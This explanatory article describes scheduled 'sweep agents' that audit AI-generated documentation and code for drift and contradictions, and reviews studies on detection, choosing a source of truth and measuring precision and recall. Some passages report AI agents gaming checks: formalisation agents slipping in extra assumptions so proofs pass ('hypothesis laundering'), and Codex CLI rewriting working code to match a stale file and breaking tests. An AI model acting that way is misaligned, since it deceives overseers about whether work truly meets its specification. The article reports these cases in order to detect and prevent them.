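# Sweep agents: automated auditing, correction and escalation for AI-generated documents and code

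## What is a sweep agent, and why check finished work again?

A sweep agent is an AI agent that runs on a schedule and checks existing documents and code, mostly written by other AI agents, for errors and contradictions. It corrects each problem itself or passes it to a person. Several software companies described such agents in 2026, when coding agents could produce text and code faster than the people responsible for it could read it.

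An artifact is anything lasting that the agents produce, such as a document, source file, configuration file or dataset. A sweep is one scheduled pass over a body of artifacts to look for problems. A finding is a suspected problem from a sweep, together with its location and the evidence for it, and some findings are false alarms. In an automatic correction, the agent's change takes effect without a person approving it first. In an escalation, the agent passes the finding to a person, who decides what to do. Many corrections and escalations go through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared repository (the common store of a project's files) that people or other agents can review before it merges into the shared version. A pull request that merges without a person's approval is also an automatic correction.

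Sweep agents have no settled name. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), an account of a project at OpenAI, describes a "doc-gardening" agent and a recurring cleanup process. Böckeler's *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comment on that account from the consultancy Thoughtworks, groups both under "garbage collection". GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) includes a "Blog Auditor" that writes reports and changes nothing. Elastic's *Meet the Docs Patrol* describes weekday scans for documentation that has fallen behind the code, and Slite's *Self-maintaining documentation* advertises the same design for company handbooks. The word "sweep" appears in a guide from the software vendor MindStudio to building an "overnight docs sweep loop".

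### Three files and one timeout

Suppose a service's code sets a timeout of 30 seconds, after which the service gives up on a request. The API reference, which programmers consult when they write software that calls the service, lists the timeout as 60 seconds. A setup guide also lists 60, because its author copied the number from the reference. A programmer who trusts the guide will write a program that waits 60 seconds for an answer, even though the service gives up after 30.

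Each of the three files passed its own gate, a check that a single change must pass before a team accepts it. The reference passed when 60 was still correct. The guide passed because its reviewer found that it matched the reference. Later an agent lowered the timeout in the code from 60 to 30, and the tests passed because none of them checked the timeout against the documentation. The code now disagrees with both documents, and no gate was set up to check for that.

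This gradual loss of agreement between artifacts that should agree is called drift. Repairing it requires knowing the source of truth, which is the artifact that counts as right when two disagree. Here it is probably the code, since the code determines what the service does. But the cut to 30 may have been a mistake, in which case the two documents are right and the code is wrong. The guide's 60 was copied from the reference, so the two documents together are no stronger evidence than the reference alone.

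Even a better gate would have had difficulty catching this, partly because most gates consist of deterministic checks, which are tests by ordinary program code that give the same answer every time. Such a check can establish that a link works or that a build succeeds but not, according to GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice*, whether the written description of a function still matches what the function does. A language model can at least attempt that comparison, and a team can run one on every change. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon with such a component. After each merge, the component looks up in a registry which documents depend on the changed code and flags those that may have drifted. In a 43-day pilot it recorded no gaps, while the rest of the system found 92, mostly information that customers needed when they asked for help and the documentation lacked.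 The component's result might mean only that little drifted, but Masoero also notes that it cannot reach documents outside the registry, so the setup guide would stay at 60 if nobody had registered it.

Other artifacts go wrong even though nobody has changed anything in the repository. *READU* (2026), a study of errors in repository documentation, points out that such documents often depend on facts outside the repository. In one of its cases, the documentation for the Spring Boot framework omitted an available sign-in provider. When those facts change, there may be no pull request, and so no gate runs. A sweep runs because time has passed, and it can cover any existing work, whereas a gate covers only the change that triggered it.

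### How drift persists and spreads

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 63.2% of the 29,669 pull requests that coding agents wrote for 2,585 repositories changed code without changing any documentation file. This is a rough proxy for drift, because it counts an internal tidy-up that needs no new documentation as drift, counts an unrelated changelog edit as a documentation update, and ignores comments inside the code. The data stop in August 2025 and include no comparable figure for human programmers.

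What happened to the files afterwards matters more for the case for sweeps, because later changes are unlikely to make up for documentation that an earlier change skipped. When agents had changed a code file without documentation, a later pull request that touched the file also updated some documentation within 90 days in only 24.0% of cases. For files that had changed together with documentation, the share was 48.2%. Some of that gap arises because some projects are more careful than others. Within the same repository, the gap was about 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (3 to 35).

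Meanwhile, other agents read the stale file and act on it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested this with instruction files (usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), which a coding agent loads at the start of every session. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention while the existing code consistently used another, and had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

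Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation reversed the result, and 91.4% of choices then matched the code. In effect, Xu and Wu had told the agents which artifact was the source of truth. This was safe because they had made the file the outdated side in every project, but in a real repository somebody has to find out which side is outdated. Their experiment does show how one wrong artifact becomes several, since new code written to fit a stale file repeats the error. Files go stale in well-maintained projects too. For 24 days, an instruction file for agents in Codex CLI's own repository included a step to update a document that no longer existed.

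Agents that encounter an outdated instruction do not necessarily fix it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three instructions that had gone out of date in real repositories and had agents fix bugs with the outdated line left in, corrected or removed. No agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. With an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed only about two more tool calls than with the correct one, an increase of a third, and the researchers detected no difference for the other two instructions. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so a maintainer who looked only at the outcome would have had no reason to open the file, and the next session would encounter the same outdated line. These agents were assigned only the bug, whereas a sweep agent is assigned to keep such files current.

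### OpenAI's account of February 2026

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI arrived at the same idea after trying to do the work by hand. The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, tests, documentation, internal tools and even the first version of its own instruction file. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the product had hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers had used Codex to merge roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that building the product by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

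The team kept few gates that could block a merge. People could review a pull request but did not have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes far faster than people can attend to them, it is more efficient to correct mistakes afterwards than to hold up every change. He concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output. The policy also makes checks after the merge more important, because they have to catch the errors that no gate stopped.

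Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, which then spread. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, 20% of the working week, cleaning up this "AI slop", as they called it, after it had been merged. This did not scale, so they wrote down the rules they had been enforcing by hand and kept them in the repository as "golden principles", which are opinionated and mechanical. One rule requires agents to use shared utility packages instead of writing their own small helpers each time. Another requires them to validate incoming data or use a typed library instead of guessing at the data's shape. Background Codex tasks now regularly scan the repository for deviations from the rules, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small corrective pull requests.

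The team handled documentation in a similar way. They first tried one large instruction file, but it filled up with outdated rules that agents could not tell from current ones. They replaced it with a short file of about 100 lines that points to a structured directory of documents, and they made that directory the official record. Deterministic checks verify the directory's links and structure. Because those checks cannot cover everything, a recurring agent looks for documentation that no longer reflects what the code does and opens pull requests to fix it.

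Lopopolo's description of a sweep agent at work is unusually concrete, but it provides little evidence that sweeps work. He reports that people can review most of the corrective pull requests in under a minute and that these then merge automatically, which measures only speed. He does not report how many corrections the agent made, what share were wrong or later reversed, how much stale documentation it missed, or how much of their Fridays the engineers saved. It is also unclear how many of these merges a person reviewed first, since agents did most of the reviewing elsewhere in the project. Böckeler points out that the measures all concern the internal quality of the code, and that the account omits how the team verified that the product behaved as it should. She also notes that OpenAI has a vested interest in the belief that AI can maintain code.

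Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over to repositories without similar investment, and he writes that the team does not yet know how coherent a system written entirely by agents will remain over years. Five months is a short time to observe damage that accumulates slowly.

### Older roots

Programmers worked out much of this long before agents existed. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an IBM procedure in which a small team, usually of four, read through a design or a piece of code together. Each stage of development had exit criteria that acted as a gate, and nobody could claim that a piece of code had reached a checkpoint until its author had fixed every error known by then. Fagan was this strict because errors cost 10 to 100 times more to fix late in the process than early.

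He also separated finding errors from fixing them, and used the inspection meeting only for finding them. The moderator noted any obvious solution, but the team did not look for solutions, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. The author made the repairs afterwards, and the moderator checked that each one had been made. Fagan treated repairs as new work that could contain new errors, so if they touched more than 5% of the material, the whole team met again and reinspected all of it.

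An inspection of this kind checks a product before release. *Software Aging*, a 1994 talk by Parnas, makes the case for checking again later. Parnas gave two causes for the decline of old software. Owners fail to change it as needs change, so even a program nobody has touched can grow old. When they do change it, the work often falls to people who do not understand the original design, and each of them leaves the structure a little worse. Maintainers in a hurry skip the documentation, which makes the next change harder. Parnas remarked that it was common to find the same topic covered twice, in statements inconsistent with each other and with the code, almost exactly as in the timeout example. His remedies relied on people with the time and patience to reread old material, and he complained at length that the industry would not pay for them. A sweep agent makes the rereading cheap, but that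 does not mean its repairs will be good.

### The four steps of a sweep

A sweep has four steps: select, detect, decide and act.

The agent first selects what to read, which may be everything or only what changed recently. The "Architecture Guardian" in GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) runs every weekday on the source files that changed in the previous 24 hours. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes the instructions of an agent that reviews the last seven days of code changes in a project called OpenMS and opens a pull request to add any that are missing from the changelog. A short window reduces how much the agent has to read, but in the timeout example it would include only the code file, because nobody has edited the guide for months. The agent will find the guide only if it searches outward from the changed line or makes a slower pass over everything.

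Next the agent detects problems by comparing artifacts with one another, with written rules or with the behaviour of the running system. Here it should report a single finding that lists three locations: the code, which has 30, and the reference and the guide, which both have 60.

The agent then decides whether the disagreement is real or the guide describes a different timeout. If it is real, the agent decides which file is the source of truth, and whether that answer is safe enough for it to make the correction itself or a person should choose.

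Last, the agent acts by changing the files, opening a pull request or passing the finding on. If 30 is right, both documents need correcting. If the agent corrects only the reference, the guide will still have 60 and will contradict the page its author copied from.

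## How does a sweep find contradictions across documents and code?

To catch the timeout error, a sweep agent first lists the artifacts and chooses which to read. It extracts statements it can check against other artifacts, pairs those that should agree, and compares each pair. When two statements conflict, it records a finding with the location, evidence and severity. Pairing and comparing are the hard steps, and even when both succeed, they don't show which statement is wrong.

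### Choosing what to read

Ordinary code can list the artifacts. The list should show which files a program generates from other files, because a correction to a generated file disappears the next time the program runs.

Few teams will want to pay for a full reading every night. With 200 documents, an agent might read everything that changed in the past day plus ten more in rotation, so that it reads each document at least once every 20 nights. The rotation eventually reaches the setup guide. The agent should read riskier pages more often, such as a page about deleting customer data or one that many others copy from.

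Another advantage of recently changed files is that the agent can see what changed. Researchers call detection at the moment of a change "just-in-time" and detection at any later time "post hoc". *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a just-in-time detector that uses structured records of code changes. On public benchmarks, it outperformed fine-tuned language models such as CodeLlama by 4 to 11% on F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A sweep is post hoc, but it can recover some of this information by checking the version history for lines of code that have changed since the last edit to the document.

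### Which statements should agree?

Two documents can agree on forty points and conflict on one, so the agent breaks each document into short statements that make sense alone, such as "requests time out after 60 seconds", and compares those. This step introduces errors. If the original sentence was about file uploads and the extracted statement omits that, the agent will report a contradiction that does not exist.

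A sweep that compares every pair among 200 documents must make 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 comparisons. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) reports taking about 22 seconds to compare one function with its documentation. At that speed, 19,900 comparisons would take about five days. If each document contains 20 checkable statements, there are almost 8 million pairs of statements. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. An agent that wrongly flags only 1% of consistent document pairs would still produce about 200 false findings per pass, mostly about unrelated documents.

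A map of dependencies avoids most of this work by recording which artifacts should agree and on what. If each document depends on five others, the agent has at most 1,000 pairs to compare. The registry in Masoero's system at Amazon is one such map. A team can also build part of a map automatically, for instance by searching for every file that mentions the same setting. Any map will probably have gaps, so the agent also needs a way to search beyond it.

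*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, an agent that searches a frozen copy of the English Wikipedia for anything that contradicts a single given fact. CLAIRE uses the results of each search to decide what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up background, for example to tell apart two people with the same name. At the end, it gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a person.

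Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but a search for contradictions has to continue because another article may still contradict it. For example, in one article François de Bourbon-Montpensier receives the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some. On a separate benchmark of 955 facts, CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1%, which means it scores a random contradicted fact above a random consistent one about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. A simpler method, with one search followed by one call to a language model, reached 73.0%, so the repeated searching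 added little. These results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well do better. However, the researchers used search and CLAIRE itself to find the contradictions in the benchmark, so it probably underrepresents contradictions that are hard to find by searching.

CLAIRE's results were more convincing when it assisted people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with search engines and any other tools they chose, although the researchers already knew that the articles contained several.

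More than half of the contradictions in the benchmark (54.7%) were numerical, and in many of those the two numbers differed by exactly one, often in a date. CLAIRE's false alarms mostly came from missing context. It confused people who shared a name, treated rounded figures as conflicts, and compared statements about different periods when the extracted fact was missing its date. Company documentation has equivalents of each, such as a limit that differs between two versions of a product.

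### Comparing code with its documentation

A function's documentation usually sits directly above the function, so a sweep doesn't have to search for the text that describes it, but comparing the two is still difficult. Xu and colleagues asked language models to identify any inconsistencies in 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects in four programming languages. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90 to 97% of the functions, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82 to 91%.

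In a large share of cases, the models had found a real detail of the code that the documentation left out. But documentation leaves out most details on purpose, so a team that received all of these findings would soon stop reading them.

DocPrism, which Xu and colleagues built in response, has the model fill in a form. The model summarises the documentation and the code, then answers three questions with evidence: whether the code fails to do something the documentation describes, whether the two directly conflict, and whether the code does something the documentation omits. An ordinary program then discards every answer to the last question. This reduced the share of functions flagged to about 17%, and 63% of those had a real error.

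The researchers confirmed errors in 11% of all functions. This is a minimum, because they checked only functions that DocPrism had flagged. Each check took 5 to 15 minutes, even though DocPrism highlights the conflicting lines and explains the conflict. At that rate, one person would need 28 to 85 hours to check the roughly 340 flagged functions.

Another approach is to run the code. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text starts with any of several strings. According to its documentation, the method treats capital and small letters the same, but it actually distinguishes between them. The comparison that would reveal this happens several calls deeper in the code. GPT-4.1 mini mostly answered no when asked whether the method and its documentation were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered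 no when asked whether they were consistent.

The tool CASCADE has a model read only the documentation and write tests for the behaviour it describes. If the existing code passes them all, CASCADE reports nothing. If the existing code fails a test, the test may be wrong, so the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation. CASCADE then runs the same tests on the new version. It reports an inconsistency only if the new version passes a test that the existing code fails. The new version must also pass every test that the existing code passes, since otherwise it is probably faulty.

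Kiecker and colleagues tested this on 71 methods whose developers later corrected the documentation, and on the 71 corrected versions. CASCADE's precision, the share of its findings that were real errors, was 88%. Its recall, the share of real errors it found, was only 21%, or about 15 of the 71. The researchers deliberately accepted low recall to spare developers false alarms.

Even this precision depends on how common errors are. With equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent methods, CASCADE produced about 15 correct findings and 2 false ones. When the researchers made the test more realistic, with nine consistent methods for every inconsistent one, it produced about two dozen false findings alongside the same 15 correct ones, and precision fell to 39%. The general-purpose prompts they compared it with reached 10 to 20% precision on that set. CASCADE also found 13 previously unknown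 inconsistencies in real projects, and developers have since fixed 10 of them.

Results on artificial benchmarks can be a poor guide to performance on real code. C4RLLaMA, a model that other researchers had trained for this task, achieved 83% precision on a benchmark that paired old comments with newer code. It flagged all 500 of the Java functions that Xu and colleagues had collected, each paired with its actual comment, and its precision in a sample was 8%.

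Running a large language model over a whole repository can be expensive. *CCISolver* (2025) uses a lightweight detector to read everything and a large language model to write corrections only for what the detector flags. This saves money, but contradictions that the detector misses never reach the larger model, which might have found them.

### Programs detect the change, models judge it

In the timeout example, a short program could extract 30 from the code and 60 from the guide and report that they differ, but it could not tell whether both numbers describe the same timeout. A sweep works best when programs do as much of the extracting and comparing as possible and the model only judges whether the two passages describe the same thing. A program checks every item the same way and uses almost no compute, while a model is slower and can change its answer when the question is reworded.

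Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this division in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. They had a team of agents translate theorems from a statistics textbook into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but it doesn't check that the hypotheses match the book's. An agent that cannot prove a step can add it to the theorem as an extra assumption. The proof then passes, but the theorem is weaker than the one in the book. Wei and colleagues call this "hypothesis laundering". The assumption can also end up inside a definition, where a reader is even less likely to notice it.

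An agent called the Auditor looks for such additions. It keeps a reference document in which each hypothesis has a row with a quotation from the book, a page number and a classification. It then runs seven checks.

| Check | Who decides | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No proof contains a placeholder for a missing step | Program | Every build |
| 2. The proofs use only accepted axioms | Program | Every build |
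| 3. Each hypothesis of the main theorem matches a row in the reference document | Program detects the change, model judges it | When the theorem's statement changes |
| 4. The conclusion is equivalent to the book's | Program detects the change, model judges it | When the theorem's statement changes |
| 5. Each background constraint matches a row | Program detects the change, model judges it | When the theorem's statement changes |
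| 6. Each part of a definition has a classified origin | Program detects the change, model judges it | When a definition changes |
| 7. The hypotheses can all be true together | Model | When the hypotheses change |

Only the first two checks are fully mechanical. For checks 3 to 6, a program compares the theorem's full statement, and the definitions it depends on, with a saved snapshot and reports any difference. The model then judges whether the changed statement is faithful to the book. For example, the book might mention a covariance matrix without stating that the variances are finite. The Lean version has to state this, and the model has to recognise that the book implies it. Check 7 matters because a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other is formally true but applies to nothing.

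The classification lets the model accept a hypothesis only if it appears in the book word for word, follows from a particular sentence, or meets a specific technical need of Lean. The agents treat any other hypothesis as potential drift and try to remove it. They ask a person only when there is evidence, such as a counterexample, that the theorem needs the hypothesis. A program automatically rejects some vague excuses, including the claim that the book is informal.

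This arrangement still depends heavily on the model's judgment. The program matches hypotheses with rows in the reference document but never reads the book, so a row that misinterprets its quotation will pass. A snapshot also shows only changes, so it would not reveal a mistake already in the first version. Wei and colleagues therefore have the Auditor review that version before any proof work begins. They report that the agents resolved most discrepancies without a person, which reduces people's workload but does not establish that the resolutions were correct.

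The Auditor runs when a statement changes, not on a schedule. But like a sweep, it also revisits older rows that later work may have made outdated.

### Checking a chain of artifacts

Some chains of artifacts should express the same content in different forms. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents 300 tasks for testing agents on business software. Each task has four main parts: an instruction that describes the task, a solver that calculates the best solution, a data loader that fills the software with customers, suppliers and stock, and a verifier that grades the result. If these parts disagree, the test measures the wrong thing. In an earlier benchmark of this type, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because the verifier accepted empty responses.

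In one task, four customers want a total of 32 sound panels, but only 27 are in stock. The number 27 appears in the instruction, the loader's data, the solver's plan and the verifier. If the loader put 37 panels into the warehouse instead, an agent could reasonably fill every order from stock, and the verifier, which is still written for 27, would fail it.

Rana and Ivanov use a reviewer agent to find such mismatches. For each task, it reads seven files and follows the chain from solver to instruction to data loader to verifier. It also looks for conflicts between artifacts that are not neighbours in the chain, such as a rule in the instruction that the verifier never checks. Comparing only neighbours could miss this conflict if the rule disappeared along the way. The reviewer also compares the tasks with the business software's source code and documentation, in case a check relies on a field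 that means something else there.

For each finding, the reviewer lists the task, the exact mismatch, the evidence, the likely effect and a recommended fix. It sorts findings into critical, major and minor, and edits files only if a person explicitly asks for fixes.

The recommended fix belongs in the source files that the pipeline uses to generate the tasks, not in the task's folder. If the generator produced the wrong stock level, editing one task by hand would leave the error in every other task the same code produced, and the next run would overwrite the edit. The same applies to documentation generated from code comments.

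The project also uses a script, with no language model, to check that each task's solver, data loader and verifier agree. The script carries out the solver's solution in the business software and confirms that the verifier gives it full marks, which it did for all 300 tasks. The script doesn't read the task's English instruction, so a model or a person has to compare the instruction with the other parts. The 300 passes are evidence about the finished tasks, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer caught or missed. The reviewer acts as a gate because it checks tasks before they enter the collection, but a sweep could run the same check on tasks already there.

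### Which side is wrong?

If two statements about the same thing contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Xu and colleagues give the example of a TypeScript function that is documented as returning the highest index plus one but returns the highest index. The code may have a bug, or the documentation may have been wrong from the start, and nobody can tell which from the function alone. The researchers point out that tools which automatically rewrite the documentation are built on the assumption that the code is correct.

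The simplest way to choose is to declare a source of truth in advance. Wei and colleagues picked a single textbook because the standard textbooks state the same conditions slightly differently, and an assumption that an agent had added without justification could easily look like a condition from another book. Xu and Wu did the same with their sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation. Declaring a source works as long as that source is right. Rana and Ivanov generate all the parts of a task from one specification, and they acknowledge that the specification can omit a business rule or get one wrong. The parts then all agree with one another, so a sweep that only looks for contradictions won't find the error.

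A declaration can also be too broad. "The code is right" is a good rule for what the service does today, but a team that also applied it to what the service should do could never use its documentation to discover a bug.

Running the code shows what it does, which is sometimes enough. An agent could send the service a slow request and see it time out after 30 seconds. That would rule out another setting overriding the 30-second limit, but it wouldn't show whether anyone intended the change. Similarly, CASCADE's tests can show that code and documentation disagree, but not which one is wrong. The documentation was wrong in all 71 of its test cases only because the researchers had collected them from corrections to documentation. Running the code isn't always possible, either. Kiecker and colleagues had to drop 36 of their 107 inconsistent methods because they could not get the old projects to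 run.

External evidence can show what is true or what someone intended. Semnani and colleagues say that correcting a contradiction on Wikipedia requires going back to the original sources. For software, the equivalent might be a contract, a supplier's specification or the discussion where a team agreed on the timeout. This evidence can be hard to find, describe an older version, or conflict with other evidence of equal standing. An outside page may also have copied its number from the documentation the agent is checking.

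Recency is an unreliable way to decide which file is right, even though the dates are always available. In the timeout example it favours the code, which changed last, but that change may have been accidental. A file's date also shows only when somebody last edited anything in it. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in the setup guide tomorrow, the guide becomes the newest of the three files and still has the wrong number.

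A widely used dataset of code comments gives some evidence of how unreliable edit history can be. Its creators automatically labelled an old comment as inconsistent with the new code if the comment had changed along with the code, and as consistent if only the code had changed. When they checked a sample by hand, 26 to 28% of the "inconsistent" labels and 8 to 12% of the "consistent" ones were wrong. These labels cover only whether a comment and its code disagree, which is easier to infer from edits than which of the two is right.

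Majority voting works when the votes are independent. Suppose there are only two possible values and each of three documents has an 80% chance of containing the right one. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one document copied its value from another, those two always outvote the third, which is the only independent check. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, no better than a single document. In the timeout example, one of the two files with 60 copied its value from the other. If the agent changes the code to 60, the next sweep will find three files in agreement.

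The same problem arises when an agent asks one model several times and counts the answers. Kiecker and colleagues asked one model four versions of the question. On the balanced set, where random guessing would have a precision of 50%, the individual versions had a precision of 53 to 59%. Counting only unanimous verdicts gave a precision of 54% and found just 10% of the errors. The model evidently repeated many of its mistakes across the four versions.

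An agent should therefore count two files as one source if one took the value from the other, which version history often shows. In the timeout example, the most useful evidence in that history may be the pull request that lowered the timeout to 30. If its description gives a reason for the new value, the two documents are out of date. If the change was part of an unrelated cleanup and nobody mentioned it, the code may well be wrong, and a person who knows the service should look at it.

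## How much does an audit miss, and how often is it wrong?

The quality of an audit depends on its recall (the share of real errors it finds) and its precision (the share of its findings that are real errors). If recall is low, many errors stay in place. False findings waste the time of whoever checks them or, if the agent makes corrections itself, lead it to change text that was right. A team can measure precision by checking every finding, but recall is harder to measure because the team also needs to know how many errors the audit missed.

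### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose a company's documents contain 10,000 checkable statements, and 1% of them are wrong. A sweep flags 80% of the wrong statements and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct statements | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Precision is 80/278, or about 29%. More than two thirds of the findings are false alarms, even though the agent misjudges only one correct statement in 50, because there are 99 correct statements for every wrong one. If p is the share of statements that are wrong (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

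precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the agent could flag only about 9 of the 9,900 correct statements. CASCADE's precision fell for the same reason when its developers tested it on a set where errors were rarer.

Precision also falls as the team corrects errors. If it corrects all 80 errors the sweep found and nothing else changes, 20 remain. An identical second sweep would find 16 of them along with about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 7%. The actual precision would probably be lower, since the first sweep already missed these errors.

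Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a misleading measure of this sweep. The sweep judges 97.8% of the statements correctly, but an agent that flagged nothing would score 99% while catching no errors.

### Nine rounds over eight files

In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) reports repeated audits of a system he works on. The system processes tickets from Jira, a work-tracking tool, in seven stages, each run by a Claude agent with its own specification file. An eighth file contains rules that all the stages share. Claude agents audited the eight files, 7,152 lines in total, against a checklist of seven kinds of inconsistency, with fixes between rounds. Over about five weeks, nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, 51 in total.

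The agents' findings depended on which files they read together. In the first two rounds, they read one file at a time. From round 4, they compared files that produce data with files that consume it, and they found all five mismatches between them in rounds 4 to 8. Calboreanu considers the one from round 8 the most consequential. One stage wrote a ticket's priority into a field called "priority_score", but the next stage looked for "fix_priority" and could have ended up with an empty list and no error message. Each file made sense on its own, so repeated passes by an agent reading one file at a time could not have found the mismatch.

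Opening all the files at once didn't guarantee that an audit would find every defect either. Round 6 was the first to load all eight files, and it found one defect. Rounds 7 and 8 found five more. Fixes made between rounds may have introduced some of those, and round 7 also covered changelogs and example data. But if all five were already there, round 6 found one of at least six defects. Finding no defects in round 9 is therefore weak evidence that none remained, and Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two clean passes.

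The study doesn't give recall or precision, because nobody knows how many defects the files contained and Calboreanu doesn't count false alarms. He was auditing his own system and classified the defects by himself. The audit method also changed between rounds, so the counts reflect both fewer remaining defects and a better search. A single pass with all eight files and the final checklist might have found most of the 51 defects, but he didn't test this.

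### Checking papers against their code

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide enough data to calculate both measures. They built ReAgent, which checks whether research papers written by AI agents match the code behind them. ReAgent turns each claim in a paper into a structured record of the method, dataset, settings and reported result, then finds the corresponding code and notes anything missing or different. After this static check, it runs the experiments. It is allowed to repair a file path but not to change the method. It classifies each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. In one blocked case, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page.

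The study began with 188 repositories from an automated research system and excluded 92 that lacked a report, code or data. Twenty-eight of the remaining 96 had at least one problem visible without running the code. The most common problems were code that differed substantially from the described method, and test data that had leaked into training.

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex and Static-Audit, an adaptation of an earlier tool for finding flaws in automated research. All three used GPT-5.4. The table covers only the static check. Its counts and precision follow from the percentages they report. The last row shows a program that approves everything.

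| System | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 94 | 28 | 100% | 30% | 31% |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 68% | 29% | 42% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 82% | 59% | 78% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 71% |

Static-Audit flagged almost every repository, so it caught all the faulty ones. ReAgent did much better with the same model, so the difference probably came from its procedure, although Static-Audit was designed for a somewhat different task. Still, about two in five of ReAgent's flags were wrong, in a collection where 29% of the repositories had real problems. If only 1% had problems and ReAgent's error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

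ReAgent correctly judged whether the code reproduced the reported results for 91% of repositories, and Codex did so for 79%. The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 repositories, but 8 of these still had a mismatch between paper and code. An audit that only ran the experiments would have passed all 8, while ReAgent's static check caught 7. A sweep that relies on tests has the same weakness, since a program can produce the expected number by a method its documentation doesn't describe.

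The 82% recall covers only known problems. Three Claude models proposed problems, and three of the researchers verified them and also inspected the repositories that seemed clean. If both the models and the researchers missed a problem, the scoring treats it as absent. Scoring was also per repository, so a system could get credit for flagging a repository with a problem for the wrong reason.

### Agreement with another reviewer

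Some evaluations report how often an auditor agrees with another reviewer, but agreement can be high even when the auditor finds few errors. *AI Agents-as-Judge* (Dasgupta and Shankar, 2025) compared a group of reviewing agents with people on 50 business documents of five to seven pages. The abstract reports 99% "information consistency" for the agents, against 92% for people, and 95% agreement with expert judgment. It omits the factual accuracy scores, which were 86% for the agents and 98% for people.

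These percentages are hard to interpret. The paper first defines consistency as getting the same result when the review is repeated, and later as whether the terms and figures within a document match. It doesn't report precision, recall or the number of errors in the documents. If most sections were free of errors, an agent that approved everything would also agree with the experts most of the time. Dasgupta and Shankar caution that this was a prototype in a controlled environment. The agents were faster, taking 2.5 minutes per document instead of 30.

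*Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) uses a benchmark that requires reviewers to locate and diagnose specific defects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.328, about half the 0.664 that human reviewers scored on a separate sample.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system close to a sweep. On a schedule, agents using GPT models find experiments on collaboration between people and AI, decide which qualify, extract the results and update a combined estimate. An audit agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecks a random sample of 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts. In the numbers extracted from 30 papers, it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

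The 83% agreement is barely higher than the 82.5% expected from an auditor that always answered "exclude", because only 420 of the 2,403 papers that reached the full-text step qualified. Always answering "exclude" would produce about 84% agreement at the earlier step. The full-text disagreements were all cases where the auditor couldn't obtain the paper, so they are weak evidence about its judgment. The samples were also small. Agreement on 25 of 30 papers is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 93%, and finding no wrong numbers in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost one paper in ten.

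Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because two models can make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 90 right. They agree on all 100 if they get the same 10 wrong, but on only about 82 if their mistakes are independent. When they agree on all 100, neither agent can catch any of the other's mistakes.

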